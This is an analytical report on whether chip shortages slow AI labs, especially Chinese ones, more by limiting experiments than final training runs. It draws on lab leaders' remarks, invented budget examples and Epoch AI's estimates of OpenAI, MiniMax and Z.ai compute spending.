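# Experiment compute and the pace of research at AI labs short of chips

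## What experiment compute is and how a shortage could slow research

Experiment compute is the computing power that an AI lab (a company that builds large AI models) uses for testing ideas, tuning and trial runs, rather than for producing a released model or serving users. AI labs buy or rent thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and divide them among several jobs. The training run that produces a released model comes after months of smaller runs, many of which produce nothing useful.

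Some researchers and analysts conclude that a chip shortage slows a lab more by limiting how many ideas it can test than by limiting the size of its largest model. If they are right, a lab with few chips falls behind in methods as well as in scale, and US restrictions on chip sales to China work partly by slowing research inside Chinese labs. If they are wrong, a good team may be able to use its ideas to make up for much of the hardware it lacks. The question also concerns compute-poor startups and university groups in any country, meaning those with roughly a tenth or less of the compute of the leading developers of their time.

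### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, lists three inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute covers the hardware, software and infrastructure that developers use to build and run AI systems. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes total operations from hardware capacity, which is the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. A lab short of chips can still reach a large total by letting a run go on for longer, but those chips can't test anything else until the run ends.

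A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. To get from operations to GPU-hours to money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H800, made for the Chinese market, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training reaches 15 to 35% of that, or about 0.5 to 1.25 quintillion (10¹⁸) useful operations per GPU-hour.

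DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million, which startled people who had assumed frontier models cost far more. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to the US Congress in 2025 that the figure covers only the final, successful run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before.

The final training run produces the version of a model that a lab releases. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text across trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and post-training, which turns the result into a useful assistant. R&D compute consists of experiments, the generation of synthetic training data and final runs. Serving compute, also called inference compute, is what a lab uses to answer users' requests, and it competes for chips with everything else.

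Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts this progress at roughly 2 to 6 times per year, and says the training compute of the most compute-intensive models grows about 5 times per year. The improvement from a single method is measured by its compute-equivalent gain. For example, a technique that needs 100 chips to do what used to take 150 has a gain of 1.5.

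Ablations and hyperparameter sweeps are two common kinds of experiment. An ablation removes or changes one component of a model or recipe to measure what that component contributes. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it built the small open model SmolLM3, uses the word for nearly any trial in which one thing changes. A hyperparameter sweep is a set of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model adjusts after each batch of data.

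US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese labs can get. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls date from October 2022, have changed several times since, and cover the strongest AI chips, much of the machinery for making them, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports to China case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, cap shipments of each product at half its US volume, and presume against a license for anything stronger. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have also needed a license for chips in data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to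 a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). These rules limit a lab's total compute without distinguishing experiments from final training runs, so the lab decides what to cut.

### Three claims that people often merge

Statements about chips and research tend to run together three claims of very different strength:

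- (a) Less compute slows research at all.
- (b) It slows research more through fewer experiments than through smaller final runs.
- (c) Experiment compute limits progress more than talent, data or willingness to take risks.

Claim (a) is easy to accept. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* says that researchers have to run experiments to develop and validate new methods, so restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress. But the claim would be true whether the slowdown was 2% or 80%.

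Supporting claim (b) requires comparing two uses of the same chips. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim come close to doing this in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), where they write that better access to chips lets American companies "run far more experiments than their competitors". But they also say that scarcity constrains both experimentation and scaling, and they do not rank the two. Complaints from researchers about a lack of chips support claim (a) but leave (b) open. Showing that a lab uses most of its compute for experiments would not establish (b) either, because the lab could still gain more from putting the next chip into the final run.

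Claim (c) compares experiment compute with other inputs to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of experiment compute, human labor and high-quality data as possible bottlenecks. Which one limits research depends on how complementary the inputs are, because the harder it is to replace one input with another, the more a shortage of it holds back the rest. At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on January 10, 2026, Yao Shunyu, a principal researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, named chip production among China's main bottlenecks. But Yao called subjective factors more important, above all the small number of people willing to take very risky bets (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Hugging Face rates data curation as by far the most influential part of training a language model.

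These rival explanations are hard to separate in practice. Teams find good data by training small models on different mixtures, so good data are partly a product of experiment compute. A researcher with sound judgment needs fewer trials to find a good method. A team's willingness to take risks may depend on how many failures its budget allows. One can also believe (b) and reject (c), because compute might affect research mainly through experiments and still matter less than who chooses them.

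### How a lab tests an idea

Labs seldom design a model from scratch. Hugging Face advises teams to start from a proven design and change it piece by piece, adopting no change without testing that it helps. It gives the example of Moonshot, a Chinese lab, which started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3 to build its Kimi K2 model.

A team first tests a change on a small scale by training a miniature model with and without it and comparing the results. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), Hugging Face's standard trial was to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens of text. This took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or some 300 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The difference in model size was larger at Moonshot, which ran some of its ablations for Kimi K2 on a model with 3 billion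 parameters, half a billion of them active at a time. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active.

The team then runs a sweep, repeating the trial at several settings, because a new method rarely works best at the old method's settings. A new optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, may need a lower learning rate, and at the old rate it can look worse than the one it would replace. Testing every combination of five learning rates and four batch sizes takes twenty runs for one idea. Hugging Face warns against exhaustive searches because the number of runs grows so quickly.

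Ideas that survive go to a larger trial. For SmolLM3 this meant the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of the eventual 11 trillion, a little under 1% of the final run. Hugging Face's experience is lopsided in a useful way. A change that hurts a small model is safe to drop, while a change that helps one needs more tokens and a bigger model before anyone should rely on it. (How far small tests predict large runs is a dispute of its own.)

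Then the team combines the surviving changes. Two changes that each help alone may do nothing or cause harm together, because the parts of a model interact. Hugging Face adds each successful change to the baseline and tests the next one against the new version. Teams with spare compute can also remove changes from the finished recipe one at a time to see whether each still helps. Part of this work has to happen in order, since a team can't test the second change against the new baseline until it has settled the first.

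The last check is a trial near full scale, which takes a lot of compute. At a leading lab, this is a near-frontier experiment. Suppose one lab has a tenth of another's compute and both divide their compute in the same way. A trial at 10% of the scale of the larger lab's final run would then use as much compute as the smaller lab's entire final run.

After that the lab commits to the final run, which can still hit unexpected problems. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations over the course of the SmolLM3 project, but it still restarted the final run after a trillion tokens because of a problem that had not shown up in its smaller tests.

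A shortage of chips can affect each of these steps. The lab can try fewer ideas, since, as Hugging Face puts it, "The more ablations we can run, the more hypotheses we can test". The lab can also test the same number of ideas with coarser sweeps. A good method tried only once, at the wrong learning rate, then looks bad, and the team drops it without learning of the mistake. Or the lab can make each test smaller, but then it knows less about what will hold up in the final run.

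Having fewer chips can slow research even when the total compute used is the same, because trials have to queue. Suppose a team needs to run 100 trials like Hugging Face's, each taking a day and a half on eight chips. On 192 chips, the number Hugging Face set aside for ablations, 24 trials run at once and all 100 take about a week. On 48 chips, only six run at once and all 100 take about 25 days. The second team waits more than three times as long before it can act on the results, and it waits again at every later step. Hugging Face believes that speed of iteration consistently sets successful training teams apart. Its examples of fast teams are Qwen and DeepSeek, two Chinese groups, which fit this argument poorly because whatever queues they face have not kept them from releasing models quickly.

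Labs may also be able to recover some of the lost time. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and people stop to debug. A lab with a long queue of experiments has a strong incentive to reduce this waste.

Analysts disagree about whether a shortage of compute makes labs more or less willing to risk failure. RAND's article compares training a model to a chemical experiment, in which a company tries many mixtures before it settles on a formula and throws the failures away. On this view, a lab with few chips has little compute to waste and will favor changes that are likely to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues the opposite: scarcity pushes compute-poor labs toward risky "moonshots" that could save a great deal of compute, while leading labs may keep to tried recipes because a failed gamble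 in a much larger run wastes much more compute. These views can both be true because they concern different steps, and a compute-rich lab loses little when a trial fails but a lot when its final run does. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also grants that compute-rich labs have an advantage in testing, because finding out whether a method scales takes a lot of compute.

### An invented budget

In a made-up example, one unit is the compute a leading lab uses for its final run. The lab starts with 100 ideas and gives each five runs at 0.1% of the final run's compute, which uses 0.5 units. Twenty ideas pass and get five runs each at 1%, which uses 1.0 unit. Five of those get two runs each at 10%, which uses another 1.0. Testing therefore takes 2.5 units, and the lab needs 3.5 units including the final run.

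A hypothetical second lab has 1.5 units. It can respond in two ways, or mix them, and the table compares each unmixed response with the first lab's plan. Run sizes are percentages of the leading lab's final run.

| Stage | 3.5 units | 1.5 units, same final run | 1.5 units, everything smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 100 ideas, 5 runs each at 0.1%: 0.50 | 20 ideas, 5 runs each at 0.1%: 0.10 | 100 ideas, 5 runs each at 0.043%: 0.21 |
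| Larger trials | 20 ideas, 5 runs each at 1%: 1.00 | 4 ideas, 5 runs each at 1%: 0.20 | 20 ideas, 5 runs each at 0.43%: 0.43 |
| Trials near full scale | 5 ideas, 2 runs each at 10%: 1.00 | 1 idea, 2 runs at 10%: 0.20 | 5 ideas, 2 runs each at 4.3%: 0.43 |
| Final run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

If the second lab insists on a final run as large as the leader's, it has 0.5 units left for testing and can start with only 20 ideas. A 2.3-fold cut in its total budget becomes a fivefold cut in experiments because the final run does not shrink. The lab could instead use the 0.5 units to give all 100 ideas a single small run and 20 of them two runs at 1%, but it would then start the final run having done almost no sweeps and no trial near full scale.

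The fivefold figure depends on the proportions assumed in the example. Trials at 0.1% and 1% are close to what Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3, but the final run takes 29% of the leading lab's budget, which is higher than the shares Denain and Wu estimate for the three companies they studied. The multiplier weakens as the final run's share falls. At 10%, the same 2.3-fold cut would reduce testing 2.7-fold.

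Alternatively, the second lab could shrink every run and still test as many ideas with as many trials as the leader. Its final run would then be 0.43 units, and its biggest trials would reach 4.3% of the leader's final run instead of 10%. At the growth rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, about 5 times per year, a 2.3-fold smaller final run puts a lab roughly half a year behind in training compute.

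A ratio from the economics literature captures the difference between the two responses. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines the number of near-frontier experiments that a firm can run as

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x is at least 1 and stands for the benefit of extrapolating from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale predict the full-size result accurately, x is 1,000. Leaving x aside, the ratio is 2.5 for the leading lab, 0.5 for the lab that keeps the same final run, and 2.5 again for the lab that shrinks everything. (That last lab is measuring itself against its own, smaller frontier. Its tests add up to only 1.07 of the leader's units.) Better algorithms do not raise the ratio, the paper adds, because they stretch research compute and training compute in the same proportion. A lab cannot escape the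 squeeze just by becoming more efficient. It would have to get better at learning from small tests, which raises x, or accept a smaller final run.

Which response is better depends on how much each idea improves training. In an invented example, every idea that reaches the last stage works and brings a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3, and gains multiply. The lab that shrank everything has five improvements, worth a factor of 3.7 together, so its 0.43-unit run performs like 1.6 units of the old recipe. The lab that kept its final run has one improvement and performs like 1.3 units. If each gain is 1.1 instead, the second lab does better, at 1.1 units against about 0.7. The two labs break even at a gain of roughly 1.24 per idea. Claim (b) is about this comparison, although real gains don't multiply this neatly and some vanish at larger scale. A budget alone cannot settle the claim, because the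 result also depends on the gain per idea. A sensible lab would cut both its experiments and its final run, until an extra chip was worth the same in either use. The shortage would then show up partly as missing experiments and partly as missing scale.

The example also assumes that the second lab picks its 20 ideas blindly. Suppose instead that its researchers could tell in advance which five of the 100 would work. Running those five through the small and larger trials would take 0.275 units, and two runs at 10% with all five changes combined would take another 0.2. That fits within the 0.5 units left over, so the lab would start its full-size final run with every improvement the leader had. Nobody has judgment that good, but any skill at ranking ideas before testing them moves a lab in this direction, which is the serious case for talent under claim (c).

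A lab behind the frontier can learn some of what works from publications and rumors, by studying a leading model's behavior, or by training on that model's output. Denain and Wu expect that such a lab could, in theory, skip much of the compute-intensive exploration. If so, a shortage would most slow a lab trying to find something that nobody else has found.

### Qwen's 1.8B model

At the Beijing summit, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the small models in the family go back to an internal one with 1.8 billion parameters, which the team used for pre-training experiments. Resources were limited and "you can't run every experiment on 7B", the 7-billion-parameter size, he said in ChinaTalk's translation, so the team validated its ideas on the smaller model. For the same amount of text, training compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the team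 could run nearly four tests at 1.8 billion parameters with the compute needed for one at 7 billion.

In terms of the invented budget, Qwen kept up the number of its trials by making them smaller, which meant using a less capable test model. Alibaba Cloud's notes on the chat version, *Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, report a score of 43.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects on which guessing earns about 25%. The 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 55.8%. The weaker the test model, the more abilities it barely has, and an experiment cannot measure improvements in those. Lin's account shows that the team chose the size of its experiments to fit the chips it had, but not how much faster it would have moved with enough chips to test everything at 7 billion parameters. Small stand-in models are also normal practice at labs with far more hardware.

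People with less compute than Alibaba later used the model too. When a junior colleague urged Lin to release it, Lin did not see the point, since the model was almost unusable by 2023 standards. The colleague answered that many master's and doctoral students did not have enough compute to experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, and that with a 1.8-billion-parameter model a lot of them could finally graduate on time.

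## What researchers at Chinese labs say about their compute

Lin Junyang told the story of the 1.8-billion-parameter model in a prepared talk. In a panel discussion at the same summit, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20% and called that very optimistic. He had begun by saying that US compute may be ten to a hundred times "ours". He said OpenAI and other US companies put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while at Qwen, in ChinaTalk's translation, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

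A second translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), opens with a summary that describes China's compute as a whole as "already stretched thin". In both translations, though, Lin's own words don't make clear whether "ours" means Alibaba's compute or the country's. Lin had said in his talk that much of Qwen's business is tied to Alibaba Cloud's clients, so "delivery" seems to mean work for customers, and his complaint is mainly about the compute used to serve them.

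Serving can widen a gap in research compute. Lin gave no percentages, but as an invented example, suppose a US lab has 100 units of compute and uses half for serving, while a Chinese lab has 10 units and uses 80% for serving. The US lab has 50 units left for R&D and the Chinese lab has 2, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a 25-fold gap in R&D compute. Lin also didn't say how Qwen divides its remaining compute between experiments and final training runs. By contrasting American research with Qwen's deliveries, he implied that experiments suffer, but having little compute left also means small final runs.

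Lin then asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. It sometimes looks to his team as if the rich waste GPUs on training things that turn out to be useless. A poor team has to fit its algorithms closely to its computing infrastructure, which a rich team has little reason to do. He hoped that poverty might also push Chinese companies to design chips and models together. Alibaba had already missed one chance to do so. In 2021 its chip team, which needed three years to bring out a chip, asked Lin whether models would still use the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, by then. He wouldn't commit to an answer, and he regrets not pushing harder, since models do still use it.

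The remark about waste is hard to assess because training runs that test an idea usually lead nowhere. If US labs could have predicted most of their failures, the extra experiments gained them little; otherwise, the failures were a necessary part of finding what worked.

Tang Jie founded Zhipu, which hosted the summit with Tsinghua University. He said the gap between Chinese and American models might still be widening, though in Geopolitechs's version he said only that it "may not have narrowed". He added that China's strength in open models makes people feel good, but most American models are closed. He was talking about the quality of models, and he did not blame chips for the gap.

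Tang sounded less worried about compute than Lin. He warned that a lab could put another one or two billion into scaling up and get very little back, but that concerns final runs. On experiments, he recalled that universities used to have one GPU or none when companies had ten thousand. He said many universities now have a lot of GPUs and the gap may be down to tenfold, so professors have begun to work on new architectures. If Tang is right about what those professors can achieve, some useful research needs far fewer chips than a large company owns.

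### Liang Wenfeng before the leak

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it, High-Flyer, said in May 2023 that research takes more computing power and better people than replicating existing models. He told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that a company can replicate a model in a few training runs or by adjusting an open model, while research requires "all kinds of experiments and comparisons". He added that researchers always want more compute, because after a small experiment they want to run a larger one.

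High-Flyer had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at the time, and according to a Chinese press report quoted in the interview, no more than five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs. Liang was describing research at a well-equipped lab and did not complain about US controls. But if copying takes a few runs and original work takes many, as he said, a shortage of chips should hurt original work more.

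In a second interview with Yu, in July 2024, Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He did not say whether the bans hurt experiments or final runs more. He also estimated that the best Chinese methods needed about twice the compute of the best international ones because of weaker model structure and training dynamics, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data, or about four times the compute for the same result. A lab with that handicap and a tenth of a rival's chips would get as much out of training as the rival would with a fortieth of its chips.

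But in the same interview Liang argued that more investment does not bring more innovation, since otherwise the big companies would already have a monopoly on it. What China lacked, in his view, was confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people. Anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without approval, he said, which sounds unlike a lab where every experiment waits in a long queue. (It might also mean that a small staff made modest requests.)

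Xu Bing, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told a technology forum in May 2024 that among compute, data and talent, the gap with the US was largest in compute. Trivium China's *The big China-US compute gap* (2024) reports that he put the gap at tenfold. That figure describes the gap in chips, but not how much research is lost because of it.

### The leaked investor call

Liang's most detailed remarks are also the least certain to be authentic. In May 2026 he met investors online for about four hours during DeepSeek's first outside funding round, and in July a purported transcript of the meeting spread on the Chinese internet. DeepSeek has not authenticated it. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, an article for the news outlet Yicai, Zhang (2026) worked from minutes of the meeting and noted that neither the company nor Liang had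 confirmed them. Feng (2026) reported the same lack of confirmation in the *South China Morning Post*.

More than one version of the discussion has been published. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese outlet, published a lightly edited text based on more than three hours of discussion. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter from Momentum Works, translated part of the question session and warned that the speaker had not confirmed the recording. It also had to guess what a garbled technical term meant.

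Some indirect evidence suggests that the document is genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the company had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. Bloomberg, which published the article, had not verified the posts. Liang would have had less reason to be angry with his investors if the remarks had been invented, so their general content is probably real. Individual sentences and figures are less reliable. For example, the minutes put DeepSeek's hardware at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. An introduction to the English translation of Liang's 2024 interview had quoted the analyst Dylan Patel's guess of more than 50,000 chips of that generation. The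 two figures are hard to reconcile unless one includes machines that the other leaves out.

The table lists Liang's reported remarks. The first follows Zhang, those on exploratory research and data follow The Low Down, and the rest follow the Chinese text.

| Subject | What Liang reportedly told investors | Use of compute |
|---|---|---|
| The gap with the US | All the visible differences in talent, models and applications come from compute | Not specified |
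| Talent | Chinese researchers are as able, but get fewer chances to experiment and so fall behind | Experiments |
| Chips arriving in 2026 | They are enough only for more experiments on models with tens of billions of active parameters | Experiments |
| The largest US models | These have about 800 billion active parameters, and training one would take some 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips | Final runs |
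| Attempting a model that size | DeepSeek could force such a run through, but could not do enough research beforehand | Experiments and final runs |
| Exploratory research | It needs very few chips, and mainly ideas | Experiments |
| High-quality data annotation | Time limits it, and money and chips do not | None |
| Sales to businesses | Demand limits them in the end, and compute does not | Serving |
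| Reaching human-level AI | Keeping the team together is the one essential, and other shortages would cost perhaps a year | Not specified |

Liang's remark about forcing a run through comes closest to the claim that a chip shortage slows research more by preventing experiments than by shrinking final runs. He treats the large run as barely possible for DeepSeek and the research before it as out of reach. But the wording is weak evidence, because elsewhere in the call he reportedly said that DeepSeek could not pay for a model of that size even with all of the 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) it was raising. Huawei's chips would not make up the shortfall either. Liang reckoned that four of its newest chips do the work of one GB300, and Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That allotment is equivalent to about 4,000 GB300s, or 8% of what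 the large run would need.

In his comment on talent, Liang proposed a slower mechanism. Researchers get better at choosing experiments by running them, so a shortage of compute that gives them less practice would lead them to choose worse ones. The talent gap would then be partly a result of the compute gap, and it would be a mistake to count it as separate evidence against the importance of chips. The idea is plausible, but Liang's only evidence for it was the comparison between the two countries, which differ in many other ways.

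Liang said, however, that exploratory research uses very few chips and does not occupy researchers full-time, because it needs many people thinking about the problem. He was answering an investor who had asked how DeepSeek divides its resources between continual learning, the unsolved problem of getting a model to keep learning after its training ends, and safer work on coding agents. He compared exploration to a lucky dip. In another answer he said that DeepSeek had many promising ideas for continual learning but had not yet made any of them work.

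This can be reconciled with the rest. Early in a search, before anyone has a working method, tests are small and most of the effort is thinking. Chips start to matter when a team has something to confirm at larger scale. Liang's 2024 account of one DeepSeek invention, a more efficient form of the attention mechanism, fits this pattern, since one young researcher had the idea and a dedicated team then spent months getting it to work. On this reading, a chip shortage hinders Chinese labs much less in coming up with ideas than in finding out which ones hold up in a large model. But this is an interpretation, and Liang may simply have been giving different investors the answers that suited their questions.

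Liang's remarks about data are harder to reconcile. He told one investor that high-quality annotation, in which people write or check the examples a model learns from, was too expensive for DeepSeek to buy on the American scale. He told another that the bottleneck was time, not money or chips, because US companies had started earlier and Chinese ones had been at it for about half a year. He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. If that is true, the claim that all differences come from compute is false as stated, because at least one of them will take about a year of human work to close, however many chips DeepSeek buys.

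Accounts of how far behind the Chinese labs are also differ. In the minutes that Zhang describes, DeepSeek puts its own lag at 12 to 18 months and hopes to cut it to three to six months. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, used a range of three to nine months for Chinese models in general in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects, May 2026). Neither source explains how the lag was measured, and the lag between released models may differ from the lag behind what US labs have in-house.

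Zhang also reports that DeepSeek believes it has achieved results comparable to those of leading US companies with about one-twentieth of their computing power. A twentyfold gap is within Lin's range of ten to a hundred. But DeepSeek's results cannot be both comparable and a year or more behind, unless it is comparing itself with what the US companies could do a year or more ago. A founder who makes this claim to investors is also promoting his company's efficiency as much as reporting a shortage.

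### What visitors heard in spring 2026

Lambert wrote his post after touring Chinese labs with a group of writers and researchers. He met people from Moonshot, Zhipu, Meituan, Xiaomi, Qwen and other teams. His impression was that a lack of Nvidia chips, which they prefer for training, limits everyone's progress, and that they would buy more if they could. They spoke well of other chips, including Huawei's, for serving users. Domestic chips can therefore relieve a shortage for users while leaving training as short of chips as before. Lambert's distinction between training and serving doesn't separate experiments from final runs, since both count as training.

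Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, did get some figures. He writes in Interconnected (2026) that some labs divide their total compute 3:1:1 between research, pre-training and post-training, and that others give about half to research. The first split puts 60% into experiments and leaves nothing for serving users, so those labs either serve very little or didn't count serving in the total. Lin describes Qwen as being in a very different position.

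According to Xu, a chip shortage makes research more worth protecting. Most Chinese labs don't have the compute for many large runs, so a failed one is a serious loss, and testing improves the odds of success. This reasoning fits labs that see experiments as the worst place to cut. They are closer to the lab in the previous section's hypothetical example that shrinks its final run than to the one that gives up most of its tests. Their shortage would then lead mainly to smaller models. Even so, 60% of a small budget may allow far fewer experiments than a US lab can run.

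When the visitors told one group of researchers roughly how many GPUs OpenAI has per researcher, the group was astonished, according to Xu. He also heard that professors send doctoral students to the labs for a year or two because no university has enough compute for their ideas. Tang had told the Beijing summit that many universities now have a lot of GPUs. Both accounts can be true if the labs still have ten times as much compute as universities.

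Another account of the trip, Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, says in its headline that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry. These reports agree, but they come from people who sat in many of the same meetings, so they are weaker evidence than separate investigations would be. Xu presents what he heard as composite observations and doesn't name the labs, so readers can't tell which remarks came from Moonshot or ByteDance, whose researchers he also met, and which came from teams with far fewer chips.

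### Caution as a rival explanation

At the Beijing summit, Yao Shunyu gave what is still the best-developed alternative to the view that a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back. He said that chip production would matter if compute were the bottleneck, but that the core issue might be whether Chinese teams can lead a new paradigm, meaning a basic change of approach such as the move to reasoning models. He argued that once somebody shows something can be done, Chinese teams reproduce it within months and sometimes do it better with very few GPUs. In his account, people are happy to take on pre-training, which is hard but known to work, while fewer take on long-term memory and continual learning, because nobody knows whether they can be done. He blamed this on the economy, the business environment, culture and a lack of time, since OpenAI had started on this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in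 2023.

A shortage of chips could produce much of the same behavior. Liang reckoned in 2023 that research takes many runs and copying only a few, so even a bold team with few chips would have good reason to work on problems that others have already solved, and it would look timid from outside. Tang thought that some young Chinese researchers are now willing to take big risks, and he wanted people like Lin to have more room for creative work and less delivery to do. On this view too, the caution comes from a shortage of resources, including time as well as chips.

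But comparisons between Chinese labs support Yao's view. Lambert found that all the labs fear ByteDance as a competitor but regard DeepSeek as having the best research taste. DeepSeek does not seem to have the most chips. In the leaked call, Liang reportedly said that Huawei had sold more of its chips to the bigger internet companies. If compute decided who takes risks, those companies should be doing China's boldest research. Liang made a similar point in 2024, when he said that money had not given big firms a monopoly on innovation. However, most of these companies also have large businesses to serve, so they may have fewer chips to spare despite having more in total.

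Both explanations apply at DeepSeek, where management gives researchers freedom to choose some of their work but hardware limits what they can do with it. Managers try to keep assigned work below half of each researcher's time. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked minutes, researchers can spend the rest on whatever interests them, as long as compute is available.

Lambert describes the culture more favorably. He thinks the labs are well suited to following quickly because their many student researchers will do unglamorous work and give up a favorite idea to improve the final model. Some technical leaders told him they doubted that a more adventurous research culture would develop soon, since it would require changes to education and incentives. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that rivalry between the labs is real, and that Lambert had perhaps missed it because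 people did not want to show it to a visitor. Researchers may also hold back in what they say about chips.

Yao has worked in both countries, so he can judge the contrast better than most of the others. But he said that US labs may differ more from one another than they do from Chinese labs. If so, a national habit of caution can explain only part of the gap.

### How far to trust the speakers

Lin and Liang are about the best witnesses to their own labs' compute, because Lin knows how much of Qwen's goes to customers and Liang knows how many chips DeepSeek has. Some of the researchers' statements also run against their commercial interest. Tang said that the gap with the US might be widening just after he had taken Zhipu public, and Lin gave China a one-in-five chance of leading while he was representing a company that sells AI.

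Their audiences still matter. Liang was speaking to people who were about to invest, and he reportedly told them he would gladly turn all their money into Nvidia chips within six months. His case was stronger if compute was the only thing DeepSeek lacked. The Beijing panel ended with the moderator calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI, and Tang had asked the government to improve the environment for research. Speakers gain by stressing the shortage in front of investors and officials. But supporters of US export controls can quote every complaint as proof that the controls work, while boasts about doing more with less help those who want to lift them. Because these incentives conflict, readers can't apply a single correction to all the statements.

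Nearly everyone in the field feels short of compute. Xu remarks that researchers at OpenAI, whose allotment astonished his hosts, would also complain about how little they have. Liang said in 2023, when he owned one of the largest clusters in China, that the thirst for compute never ends. A complaint alone therefore does little to show whether a lab has lost half its progress to the shortage or a twentieth.

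Even an honest, well-informed researcher cannot know what their team would have found with more chips. The closest thing to direct evidence would be a lab's records of how many proposed experiments it turned down, how long the approved ones waited, and how many of the rejected ideas later worked elsewhere. None of the statements here includes such figures.

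## How AI companies divide compute between experiments and final training runs

A few AI companies have disclosed what they spend on computing, and outsiders can estimate how much of that went into the models they released. The rest of their R&D compute spending is an upper limit on what they spent on experiments. Researchers at Epoch AI have done this calculation for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad). Their central estimates put final training runs at less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at all three companies.

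### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending on press reports about documents that the company had shared with investors in September of that year. The reports put the year's costs at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was amortized, meaning that it was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute. Inference brings the total to $6.8 billion.

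Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately, covering models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. The estimated total for all the final runs was about $480 million, or 9.6% of spending on R&D compute.

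The exact percentage is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs were a minority of R&D compute spending. If the research charge needed no doubling, R&D compute was $4 billion and the final runs were 12% of it. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the final runs were 7%. Using the top of every range for GPT-4.5 raises its cost to $1.2 billion, which would put the final runs at about a quarter of the $5 billion. A bigger worry is that the investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI checked the totals against OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses, and found them plausible.

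### MiniMax and Z.ai

In January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents disclosed their spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu could then replace leaked spending figures with published ones, though they still had to estimate the cost of the final training runs.

A company pays for a model's development months before releasing it, so the analysis compares each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. It compares MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases in calendar 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

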